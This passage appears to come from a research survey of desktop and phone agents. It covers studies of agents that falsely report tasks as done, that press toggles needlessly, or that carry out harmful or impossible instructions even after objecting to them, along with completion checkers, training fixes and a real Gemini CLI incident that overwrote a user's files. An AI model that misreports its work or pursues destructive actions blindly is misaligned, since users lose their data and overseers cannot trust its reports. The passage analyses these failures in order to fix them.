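| Model | Alone | Best of the other frameworks | StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | not reported | 78.9% |

Most of the improvement for the Qwen models seems to come from having any framework at all. StructAgent adds 30.6 points to Qwen3.5-27B's own score but beats the best alternative framework by only 2. On tasks that involve several applications, where a shared record ought to be most useful, Qwen3.5-27B completes 44.5% with StructAgent and 54.0% with a rival framework, Agent S3. The stronger MiniMax-M3 does improve on these tasks, from 61.6% to 69.7%.

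OSWorld-Verified is also a weak test of memory because its tasks are short. StructAgent may help more on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, but these results can't show whether it does.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues examined 83 runs in which StructAgent with Qwen3.5-27B scored zero. Errors in checking state were the most common type of failure. The verifier sometimes accepted weak evidence, missed a requirement that the agent had already met, or did not detect that a later action had undone earlier work. An entry marked "verified" was true when the verifier checked it, so the agent needs to check it again after any action that could have changed it.

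## Reporting a task as done when it is not

In a false completion, an agent stops and tells the user that the task succeeded, although the final state is wrong. Users usually read this report and not the screenshots from the run, so a false report also hides any earlier errors.

### An export that never reached the disk

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. One kind could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and the other could use only a fixed set of commands for each application. In one task, a screen-only agent running GPT-5.4 had to add three labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, save the project, and export the labels to a text file called podcast_labels.txt.

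The agent put all three labels at the right times. It then used an export dialog and declared the task done, but the text file did not exist.

Audacity's main window can look the same after a successful export, a cancelled one, or one that put the file in another folder, so the screenshot gave the agent no information about whether the file existed. The agent could have opened the folder to check, but its only grounds for reporting success were that its own actions had been plausible. It knew that an export dialog produces a file, the dialog had appeared, and nothing on the screen afterwards suggested a problem.

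Zhou and colleagues describe this as a gap in self-checking but give no rate for it. They assigned each of 80 failed runs by the screen-only agent one main cause, either failing to carry out the workflow (61.3%) or failing to find the right control (38.7%). They counted a run that also lacked a final check under whichever of these two causes fitted.

They also tested whether agents fail because they don't know the procedure. For 176 tasks, they rewrote the instructions to spell out the menus, the confirmations, and how to save or export. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5.4 fully completed 60.2% of the tasks, up from 59.7%, a difference of one task. The published example of a rewritten instruction ends with saving the project and includes no step for checking the result.

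### Stopping too early, and failing to stop

In the study of blind users, a participant asked the agent to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final "Save" button. Kodandaram and colleagues attribute such failures to the agent missing the commit point, the step at which a choice takes effect. They also saw the opposite error in Excel, where an agent created the requested sheet, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept creating more.

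Even if the file exists, its contents may be wrong. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, sorts false completions by what was wrong when the agent finished. In 40.9% to 58.0% of false completions, depending on which of the five agents was tested, the agent had produced a file, record or setting with the wrong content. In other cases, the agent had left out part of the task, put the result in the wrong place, or never confirmed that it had been saved. Agents often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully. To check podcast_labels.txt properly, an agent would need to open it and look for the three labels.

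*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) counted 1,887 runs in which a browser agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In 1,454 of them, the agent's last written thought contained a word such as "saved" or "submitted". This is only a rough measure of whether the agent believed it had succeeded, since "not saved" would also count. In another 336 runs, the agent made every required change but failed a check because it also did something it should not have done.

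In the same test, agents that read the page as text usually stopped before the task was done, while those that worked only from the screen often never reported that they had finished.

### Honest mistakes and knowingly false reports

Showing that an agent knowingly made a false report would require evidence that it recognized the failure and reported success anyway. The record of a run can show what information the model received, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model interpreted it.

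Sometimes an agent's false claim is an honest mistake because the record supports it, as when a tool returns "completed" for an action that had no effect. In the Audacity case, the agent had never looked for the file, so its claim went beyond the evidence. That was careless, but it does not show that the agent knew the file was missing.

A claim that contradicts the record looks worse, but the model may still have misread or overlooked the evidence. For example, OS-Atlas described Wi-Fi as "currently off" when the switch on screen was on, and the false statement served no obvious purpose.

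Coding agents are a useful comparison because their logs record every command and file change. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support. In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

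In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that a database's tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user pointed them out, and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table. The agent had made a real change and seems not to have known that it was useless. Its later admission is weak evidence of what it knew when it wrote the report, because by then it had been told about the errors.

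Claims about the agent's own actions are easier to test. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared what agents reported doing with what they had done on tasks with planted defects. Runs with inflated reports were 1.8 times as likely to miss at least one defect as runs in which the agent touched every file. An agent should be able to report accurately which files it has opened, but it could lose track of them over a long run.

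The paper suggests, but does not test, that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task, which could produce false reports without any intention to deceive. The clearest evidence of a knowingly false report would be a statement in the model's reasoning that the file was missing, followed by a message telling the user it had been exported. Even this would not be conclusive, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its answer.

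### How often failures look like successes

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParaGUIBench, a set of 233 tasks that several agents can share. The paper's system, ParaGUI, uses GPT-5.4 as a planner to divide each task among up to five workers running Seed-1.8. Each worker has its own desktop and sends the planner a written summary when it finishes.

ParaGUI failed 125 tasks, and in 111 of them (89%) it gave a final answer and reported success. In the other 14, a worker declared failure or the system ran out of steps. The paper calls all 14 "honest terminations", although running out of steps is not really an admission of failure.

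They read through the 111 false completions and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A worker made an error in the interface, such as a misread value or a wrong click | 59 | 53% |
| The planner divided the task badly | 20 | 18% |
| The planner combined correct results wrongly | 13 | 12% |
| A worker claimed success on an unsolved task | 19 | 17% |

In most cases, an earlier mistake made the task fail and the false report hid it. In one run, four workers edited spreadsheets. One tried to select some cells by dragging across them but moved them instead, then noticed the mistake and recovered. All four reported success, and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files were wrong. The planner never receives screenshots, so it could rely only on the workers' reports.

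About a third of ParaGUI's failures (41 of 125) were on tasks that asked it to find information. On those tasks, a "claim of success" may just be a wrong answer, which is a different problem from reporting that a file was saved when it wasn't.

The 89% is also a share of failures, whereas a user who reads "done" wants to know how often such reports are false. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent completes and g the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it reports every real success too, the share of "done" reports that are false is

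(1 − a) × g / (a + (1 − a) × g)

ParaGUI completed 108 tasks and falsely reported another 111 as complete, so about 51% of its success reports were false. If an agent completed 95% of its tasks and reported the same share of its failures as successes, about 4.5% of its success reports would be false. Users would see far fewer false reports, but they would probably also stop checking for them.

Yu and colleagues found that Seed-1.8, working alone, often stopped early with a confident wrong answer. It averaged 36.6 steps on the tasks it failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 80.1 steps on its own failures and seemed less prone to stopping early.

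*CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests models on controlling robots, reports lower rates of false success claims for newer models. When they stopped, the agents had to state whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two set-ups with Anthropic's Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. Astra's figure is based on only 20 failures. The rates may be lower because a dropped object is easier to notice than a missing file, or because some attempts ran out of budget before the agent made any claim.

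### Tasks that cannot be done

Some tasks cannot be completed, so the only correct report is that the agent could not do them. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such tasks in its set of 181 for Windows computers. The instructions might refer to a missing file or an invalid web address, or require a login that the agent doesn't have.

An impossible task is like an instruction to set a toggle that is already in the right position. In both cases, the instruction asks for a change, but the agent should see from the state of the software that there is nothing useful to do. An agent that acts on every instruction will fail at both. The agent should report the toggle task as done, but not the impossible one. An agent that stops at the right point but always reports success will therefore pass only the toggle task.

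GPT-5.2 did best among the models that worked without a special agent framework, correctly rejecting 25% of the impossible tasks. This looks like weak evidence of skill. The scores move in steps of 8.33%, so there were probably 12 such tasks and GPT-5.2 rejected three. It reached that score only when each screenshot had numbered boxes around the elements. It rejected none with plain screenshots and one with an accessibility tree added.

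A commercial agent from UiPath, running Gemini 3 Flash, rejected 50% of the impossible tasks. Li and colleagues explain this result by saying that the agent often judges tasks to be incomplete. Of the tasks that were possible, it completed only 3.03% of the easiest and none of the harder ones. An agent that gave up on every task would score 100% on the impossible ones, just as an agent that never clicks would be right about every toggle that is already set correctly.

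Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of a strong tendency towards "hallucinated success". The scores alone don't establish this, because an agent could also fail by searching for the missing file until it reached the 20-step limit.

### A completion check and a loop breaker

Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, built VLAA-GUI, a system that requires a separate check before the agent can stop. It first turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the final screen. The agent reviews these conditions at every step and may propose stopping only when all of them hold and the screen has stopped changing. A model, called separately, then compares the original instruction with the current screen and recent history. If it finds evidence missing, it sends the agent back to the task with an explanation.

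In one run, a user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation changed to red. The agent changed one master slide, a template that controls the look of other slides, and reported the task as done. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent searched for advice, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected the result again because the file was still unsaved, and accepted it only after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

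VLAA-GUI also has a three-level loop breaker. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch methods, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times in a row, the agent must change its whole approach. At the third level, another model reviews the recent history and can forbid the repeated action. Only the third level seems likely to catch an agent that keeps switching Wi-Fi on and off.

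With Claude Opus 4.6, VLAA-GUI scored 77.45% on OSWorld-Verified, above the 72.4% reported for people. Much of that score probably comes from the model, since with Claude Sonnet 4.6 a basic version of the system scored 69.19% and the full one 71.67%. The paper also gives the following scores (in percent) with one part removed at a time, under two limits on the number of steps.

| Version | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps |
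|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 63.14 | 68.77 | 71.11 | 71.67 |
| No completion check | 66.00 | 67.34 | 68.53 | 68.81 |
| No loop breaker | 58.90 | 66.95 | 69.67 | 71.63 |
| No search for advice | 62.54 | 65.82 | 68.92 | 70.04 |

The completion check raised Sonnet's score by nearly three points but lowered Gemini's by about as much when Gemini had only 50 steps. The check helped Gemini at 100 steps, so rejections may have used up steps it needed in the shorter runs. The loop breaker made almost no difference to Sonnet at 100 steps and had its largest effect at 50 steps on Gemini, which gets stuck about twice as often as Sonnet.

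Even with the check, false completion remained the most common type of failure. At 100 steps, the check reduced false completions from 105 to 91 of the 361 tasks for Sonnet, and from 102 to 100 for Gemini. Sonnet still declared success in 91.9% of its failures, and Gemini in 86.2%.

### Why a second opinion can repeat the first mistake

If an agent wrongly accepts 10% of unfinished tasks and an independent judge does the same, only 1% will get past both. The judge in VLAA-GUI is not independent, because it uses the same underlying model as the agent and so may misread the same faint switch or overlook the same requirement. It also sees the history of the agent's work, in which the task appears nearly finished. Han and colleagues cite research that found an "agreement bias" in models used as judges, a tendency to approve what an agent has done.

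A different and better model would help with misreading, but it could not supply evidence that isn't on the screen. The screenshot taken after the Audacity export did not rule out a missing file, and having more judges look at it would not have changed that. VLAA-GUI's conditions have to be visible on the screen, so the system needs a visible stand-in for any hidden fact, and the paper acknowledges that this stand-in may be inadequate.

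### Inspecting the result itself

The Interactive Reward Agent (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judges a task after another agent has finished, using evidence beyond what is on the screen. A model uses the instruction and the first and last screenshots to list the conditions that should now hold. The reward agent then tests each condition by reading files and settings, querying the application, or operating the interface. If the first piece of evidence is unclear, it looks for another, and it accepts a condition only when it finds explicit support.

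Suppose the task was to export a presentation to the desktop as res.png. A judge with only screenshots sees the presentation program, whereas the Interactive Reward Agent can look for the file on the desktop and inspect its contents.

Shi and colleagues tested the judging method on 321 recorded runs, of which only 40 involved tasks that a judge can typically assess from the screen. With GPT-5.5, the method judged 86.9% of the runs correctly, compared with 78.5% when the same model was given only the first and last screenshots. The gains were 9.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 6.2 with an open Qwen model.

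The Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 improved on the best of four existing screenshot-based judges mainly by recognising more of the runs that had succeeded (77.6%, up from 65.5%). It wrongly accepted failed runs only slightly less often, in 8 of 169 cases (4.7%) compared with 9 of 150 (6.0%). In one successful run, an agent had updated a spreadsheet with a command, but the window still showed the old numbers. A judge that relied on the screenshot called this a failure, while the Interactive Reward Agent read the file and found the new values.

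The rates of wrong acceptance may not be as low for a check inside a working agent. The recorded runs include obvious failures, whereas a final judge like the one in VLAA-GUI receives only work that has already passed the agent's own check.

A judge that reads the real state can still misjudge a run if it checks for the wrong thing. The Interactive Reward Agent's remaining errors came mainly from badly chosen conditions, including some that didn't require a change to be saved. StateAct's final check had a similar weakness. The scoring rule also counts a run as successful if more than 80% of its conditions hold, so a task with six conditions can pass with one unmet.

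Inspection also uses more tokens. With GPT-5.5, the typical judgment used about 14,900 instead of 3,050, and a few long ones raised the average to 59,500. Opening menus and running commands during an inspection may also alter the software being inspected. For a routine job, an ordinary program needs less computation and is more predictable. A few lines of code could confirm that podcast_labels.txt exists and contains "intro", "main" and "outro" at the right times, but somebody has to write them for that particular task.

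## What training data teaches about acting and leaving alone

One explanation for needless presses and false reports of success is that models learn to operate software largely from recordings of successful tasks. In most recordings, the task needed doing and nearly every step changed something. Such recordings would seldom show a person finding a setting already right and leaving it alone, clicking a button that does nothing, or recovering from a mistake.

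### How copying people could teach a model to press

In imitation training, the model receives the instruction, the current screen and the earlier steps. Training then raises the probability that it gives to the action the person took. The penalty at each step is

penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the person's action)

Suppose, using an invented figure, that the person found the switch already on in 2% of recordings of tasks like "turn on Wi-Fi". A model that ignores the switch's position can give pressing a probability of 98% and stopping 2%, for an average training loss of about 0.10 nats. Learning to read the switch perfectly would therefore reduce the loss by only 0.10. If half of the recordings needed no press, ignoring the switch would give a loss of 0.69, so learning to read it would reduce the loss by about seven times as much.

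Recordings of successful toggle tasks show people stopping when the switch is in the right position, but by then they have already pressed it. The rules "stop when the switch is right" and "press once, then stop" fit these recordings equally well, and the second doesn't require looking at the switch. A model that learned the second rule would press the switch for an alarm that was already on, and would report success even after a press that failed.

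The evidence for this version of the explanation is mixed. Wu and colleagues describe how four of the agents in their toggle test handle history. AgentCPM-GUI receives no history, so it can't count its own presses. It had the lowest rate of needless clicks of the four (30.69%, against 39.15% to 64.10%), but its prompt offers a status meaning "satisfied, no action needed", which may have helped. OS-Atlas receives a written history of its actions, yet it kept switching Wi-Fi on and off. An agent following the rule "press once, then stop" would have stopped after the first press.

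### What the recordings contain

Wu and colleagues count the actions in the test portions of three datasets of recorded phone tasks. The four agents' original training included the training portions of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Runs | Steps | Clicks | "Complete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 1,543 | 9,987 | 5,074 | 1,543 |
| AITZ | 506 | 4,724 | 2,736 | 504 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 1,666 | 25,651 | 16,658 | 1,572 |

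About 61% of the steps are clicks and 9% are "complete". The "complete" action is therefore not rare, but each run has only about one, as expected if it nearly always comes after the work is done.

These counts don't separate people who finished after changing a setting from people who found it already right. They also don't show how many clicks failed or how many steps repaired an earlier mistake. The claim that such cases are scarce is therefore an inference from how people record demonstrations, which these figures are consistent with but don't confirm.

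### Training on switches that need no press

The best test of the explanation is to add the missing cases and see whether the errors go away. Wu and colleagues did this with StaR, short for State-aware Reasoning. It trains an agent to write out three steps before acting:

1. Perceive the switch's current state in the screenshot.
2. Work out the wanted state from the instruction.
3. Compare the two, then click if they differ and finish if they match.

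The training set has 73,652 toggle samples, and in exactly half of them the right answer is to finish without clicking. The team mixed these samples with the training portions of the three phone datasets so that the agents would keep their other skills. If the team used those datasets in full, samples where the agent should leave the switch alone made up about 13% of the mixture.

The team also rewrote the reasoning in the recorded tasks that involved a toggle. They used the three-part comparison for the step with the toggle and the sentence "Target toggle not found in this screen" for the other steps, to teach the agents to use the comparison only where it applies.

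The next table shows the results on the toggle benchmark, in percent, before and after training.

| Agent | Already right: clicked | Already right: hit the toggle | Press needed: wrongly finished | Press needed: hit the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.10 → 3.52 | 28.67 → 1.52 | 1.27 → 4.23 | 52.10 → 62.95 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.29 → 3.45 | 17.62 → 1.34 | 1.71 → 4.89 | 54.94 → 59.19 |
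| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.69 → 2.54 | 11.07 → 0.95 | 3.32 → 5.50 | 60.04 → 60.53 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.15 → 3.67 | 14.66 → 1.56 | 2.32 → 4.35 | 48.97 → 58.87 |

Needless clicks almost disappeared, but missed presses rose slightly. At its new error rates, OS-Atlas does more good than harm when more than about 2.4% of accounts need changing, down from about 35% before.

Before training, OS-Atlas clicked needlessly about 50 times as often as it failed to click when it needed to. After training, the two rates were close, as one would expect from an agent that compares the current and requested states but sometimes misreads the switch. On the emulated phone where OS-Atlas had kept toggling Wi-Fi, the trained version identified Wi-Fi as already on and ended the task.

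### Data, reasoning or practice

StaR changed several things at once. The agents saw many switches that did not need pressing, learned a new way of reasoning, and got much more practice at clicking small controls. The training also updated the part of the network that processes images, so the agents may simply have become better at seeing switches.

To separate some of these effects, Wu and colleagues trained versions of OS-Atlas with one reasoning step missing. They also prompted the untrained model to follow all three steps.

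| Version of OS-Atlas | Already right: clicked | Press needed: hit the toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.10% | 52.10% |
| Untrained, prompted to use the three steps | 49.62% | 49.88% |
| Trained without perceiving the current state | 16.01% | 62.78% |
| Trained without working out the wanted state | 14.42% | 62.32% |
| Full StaR training | 3.52% | 62.95% |

Aim improved by about 10 points in every trained version, so that gain probably came from practice rather than the reasoning. Training with an incomplete chain of reasoning produced about four fifths of the fall in needless clicks, while the prompt produced about a quarter. This suggests that the training samples contributed more than the reasoning, though the complete chain clearly helped.

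Two further versions would make the test much stronger. One would be trained on the balanced samples without added reasoning, to measure the effect of the data alone. The other would be trained with the full reasoning, but only on switches that need a press. If the explanation is right, this second version should still tend to press, however carefully its training examples describe the comparison.

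Even then, the result would show that balanced data can remove the bias, but not necessarily that unbalanced data caused it. The bias could come from something else, such as training that rewards models for following instructions, and 36,826 examples of leaving a switch alone might still override it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same bias, but the explanation is harder to assess for them because their training data isn't public.

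The trained agents had an advantage in the test because its switches were much like those they had been trained on. About 93% of the training samples and 92% of the test samples come from the same dataset, Android in the Wild.

### A smaller gain on live tasks

On the 20 live phone tasks, OS-Atlas's successes rose from 2 to 11 after training, and AgentCPM-GUI's rose from 4 to 8.5 (a two-part task can earn half credit). UI-TARS rose only from 7 to 8, which could easily be chance.

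Only four of the 20 tasks started with the setting already right, so at least five of OS-Atlas's nine extra successes came from tasks that needed a change. Better aim may explain some of these. The training may also have helped the agent stop after a successful press or find the right page.

UI-TARS is the puzzling case, because its needless clicks on the screenshot test fell by more than 90%. Only four live tasks were of that kind, so it had little room to benefit, and it had to reach the right settings page before its new skill could matter. It did improve on GUI-Odyssey's recorded tasks, which span several apps. The share it got entirely right rose from 7.14% to 20.17%.

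AgentCPM-GUI, by contrast, got worse on GUI-Odyssey and AITZ. Wu and colleagues examined 463 cases that had worsened and attributed 28% to clicks drifting from their targets. Another 37% were valid alternatives that the scoring rejected, such as clicking a back icon instead of using the phone's back command. The team blames the way this model processes images. A developer who adds toggle training should therefore test the agent's other skills again.

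### Learning the labellers' mistakes

The trained agents' scores look slightly too high. In the hand check of 200 samples, about 91% of the state labels were right, so an agent that read every switch perfectly would choose the type of action scored as correct only about 91% of the time. The four trained agents did so 95.8% to 96.1% of the time.

The trained models may have learned some of the labellers' errors. For example, if both labelling models misread a particular style of switch, the training samples would teach the same misreading, and the test would count it as correct.

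If 9 labels in 100 are wrong, an agent that agrees with 96 of them must agree with at least 5 of the wrong ones. Its real accuracy is then between 87%, if it agrees with all nine wrong labels, and 95%, if it agrees with only five. Likewise, untrained OS-Atlas, which matched about 67% of the labels, was at most 76% accurate. The improvement is therefore real, but the remaining error rate could be as high as 13%, compared with the 4% measured against the labels.

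This inference rests on a check of only 200 samples, so the true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 95%. At 95%, the discrepancy almost disappears. The people who checked the labels may also have misjudged some switches. Relabelling a few hundred test samples by hand and scoring the trained agents on them would show whether the inference is correct.

### Asking how before asking whether

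A recording of a completed task shows how to do it but rarely shows a person deciding whether to do it, because that decision came before the recording began. If agents learn mainly from such examples, they are likely to start work on instructions they should question.

Shayegani and colleagues call this tendency blind goal-directedness, meaning that an agent pursues a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has three groups of 30 desktop tasks. In the first, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context, such as posting the contents of a text file that contains a death threat. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous, such as running "the script" in a folder that has two. In the third, the request is contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

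A language model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. Averaged over nine models, agents set out to do it in 80.8% of tasks and succeeded in 41.3%.

| Model | Set out to do it | Finished it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
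| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

(The other two models, both small, set out to do it about as often as GPT-5 but rarely managed to finish.)

The team wrote the tasks to provoke the behaviour and refined them in trial runs until they did so reliably, so the 80.8% figure does not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The judge agreed with human annotators in 93.75% of its decisions on 48 GPT-4.1 runs. When they disagreed, the judge tended to find the behaviour where the humans did not. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same tendency in the 2026 test of contradictory instructions described earlier.

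Shayegani and colleagues noticed what they call execution-first bias in the recorded reasoning. For example, GPT-4.1 had the death threat open on its screen and wrote about where to click and which keyboard shortcut would copy the text, but did not consider whether to post the threat. They observed this by reading individual runs and did not report how often it happened.

Besides failing to ask, agents sometimes carry out a request after objecting to it. In another run, o4-mini wrote that a requested permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000 GB partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then said it should go ahead because the user had asked. Both models had been told to think about such risks. They seem to have given the user's request more weight than their own objection, which could come from training to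 follow instructions as easily as from recordings of interface use.

The differences between models also count against recordings as the main cause. The three models in this test that were trained for computer use (Computer-Use-Preview and the two Claude models) set out to do the undesirable thing in 67% of tasks on average, compared with 88% for the other six. If learning to operate interfaces made models act blindly, those three should have done worst. But their developers probably also gave them safety training for this kind of work, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the recordings.

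Prompting helped some models greatly. One prompt told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. A second also told it to pause and reflect before each step. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 84.4% to 44.4% and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less, and the small Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. A model that does much better after a reminder evidently has some of the necessary judgement but doesn't use it by default. This is consistent with a learned habit, though it doesn't show where the habit came from.

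### Training agents to recover

Under this explanation, models are also seldom trained on examples of recovery from a mistake. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between the mistakes in three training datasets and those in 1,500 runs by 12 agents.

The datasets did contain mistakes and corrections, but the mistakes were mostly slips in carrying out an action, or errors typical of people, and were obvious at once. Agents more often planned badly or misjudged their progress, and these mistakes might not become visible until several steps later. A model trained on the datasets may therefore see many recoveries, but from mistakes that it is unlikely to make.

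To get more relevant examples, the team had agents attempt 20,000 tasks and built a branching tree of runs for each. After four initial attempts, the program performed 32 rounds of two operations:

- It replayed a successful run up to a point where the agent often chose badly, then let the agent continue, which exposed new mistakes.
- It replayed a failed run up to the mistake, then let a recovery agent continue with advice drawn from neighbouring runs.

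This produced 68 runs per task. To pick the point in a successful run, the program sampled several possible next actions at each screen and had another model judge them. A screen's fragility is the share of those actions not judged correct, plus a bonus for screens the program has rarely explored.

Training on runs that contain mistakes could teach a model to make them. The team therefore kept the mistakes in the history, where the model could see them, but trained it to reproduce only the correct steps.

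Bu and colleagues then trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four mixtures of 100,000 samples. They tested it on OSWorld and on their own benchmark, which has 1,216 cases. In each case, an agent must take over a run that has already gone wrong and finish the task.

| Ordinary steps | Recovery steps | Noticed the error | Finished after the error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (100,000) | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
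| Human (90,000) | Human (10,000) | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human (90,000) | Agent (10,000) | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agent (90,000) | Agent (10,000) | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The training sets in the middle two rows differ only in a tenth of the data. The model finished 19.5% of the damaged runs when that tenth contained recoveries from agents' mistakes, and 11.5% when it contained recoveries from human mistakes. This is a cleaner test than StaR's, and it supports the idea that the kind of mistake in the training data matters.

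Some of the gain may still come from copying a better agent rather than from more suitable mistakes in the data, because one of the agents that generated the data was Qwen3-VL-Plus, a much stronger model than the one in training. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Alibaba Cloud, which developed both the Qwen-VL models and the method.

OSWorld success was highest when recovery data made up 10% of the training mixture. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery data at all. Some trained agents wasted much of their step limit rechecking their work. Too many examples of mistakes may teach a model to look for problems that don't exist, just as too many examples of switches that need pressing may teach it to press switches that are already set correctly.

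Recovery also takes more than noticing the error. GPT-5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors when working alone and 34.6% when a separate model, Jedi-7B, handled its clicking. But with one step between the mistake and the takeover, it finished 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. Every agent finished fewer tasks when it took over later. The team's larger model, trained on 800,000 samples, finished 41.8% with one step in between and 33.2% with five.

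### Predicting the result of an action

An agent could avoid some mistakes if it knew what an action would do. A world model predicts the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action, either as a description or as an image. Developers can train one on recorded sequences of screen, action and next screen, or ask a general language model for a prediction. If an alarm is already on, the model should predict that a press will turn the alarm off.

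*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such foresight helps. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and a judge using the same underlying model picked one. In some versions, the judge also saw a written prediction of each action's result. In others, it saw a screenshot of each action's real result, and no trained world model could give it much better information. To get these screenshots, the program carried out each action in a virtual machine, then restored the machine to its earlier state.

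Some versions also received a tutorial for the task. People found 110 of the 360 tutorials online and checked them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250. The table shows the success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with a limit of 50 steps.

| What the judge saw of the future | No tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Written prediction, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
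| Written prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

A tutorial alone added 10 points. Seeing two real steps ahead added 3.2 points without the tutorial, or 4.2 with a limit of 15 steps, but almost nothing with it. Written predictions seemed to lower performance when the agent had the tutorial.

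Tutorials supply knowledge that the model's training may have lacked. The gains were larger on specialised scientific software, where the same model's success rose from 18.3% to 40.2%. On everyday software, stronger models gained less. Without a judge, a tutorial added about 11 points for the weakest of the three models and 2.5 for the strongest. This fits the earlier finding that explicitly describing the menus and confirmations barely helped GPT-5.4. Most of the tutorials also contained a plan from Gemini, which had seen the task's opening screen, so some of the gains may have come from another capable model's help.

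Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. In these runs, the judge could see real future screenshots. The most common cause was misjudging whether the current screen already satisfied the instruction, which often led the agent to stop too early. The second most common was failing to recognise progress, and the judge often chose an action that had already failed.

A world model can predict that pressing a toggle will turn an alarm off. The judge still has to identify that the alarm is already on and that the user wants it on, the same comparison that agents without a world model fail to make. StaR trains an agent to make that comparison. The judges in this study had no such training, and all three models came from the Qwen family, so a judge trained to compare predicted screens with the user's request might benefit more from them.

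## Accidents with real files, accounts and databases

Agents have made the same kinds of mistake with real people's files, email and databases. Five of the best-documented accidents happened between July 2025 and April 2026. In each, the agent typed commands or sent requests to an online service instead of clicking on a screen. The errors came from what the agent assumed, remembered or failed to check, not from a misread switch or a badly aimed click.

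### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and started moving files.

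In an analysis reported in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta explained that the Windows move command renames a file instead of moving it when the destination folder doesn't exist. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it. The example below shows the sequence with three invented files and a folder called "project".

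| Command | What the agent believed | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "project" | The folder exists | No folder |
| Move the notes to "project" | The folder holds the notes | A file named "project" that contains the notes |
| Move the plan to "project" | The folder holds the notes and the plan | A file named "project" that contains the plan |
| Move the code to "project" | The folder holds all three | A file named "project" that contains the code |

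According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then checked the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. But the old folder would be empty after either a successful move or this accident. Listing the new folder's contents would have revealed the problem, and listing them before the first move would have prevented it.

Gupta lost all but one of the files. He asked the agent to undo what it had done, but it could only search for files in a folder that had never existed. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, mentions no successful recovery.

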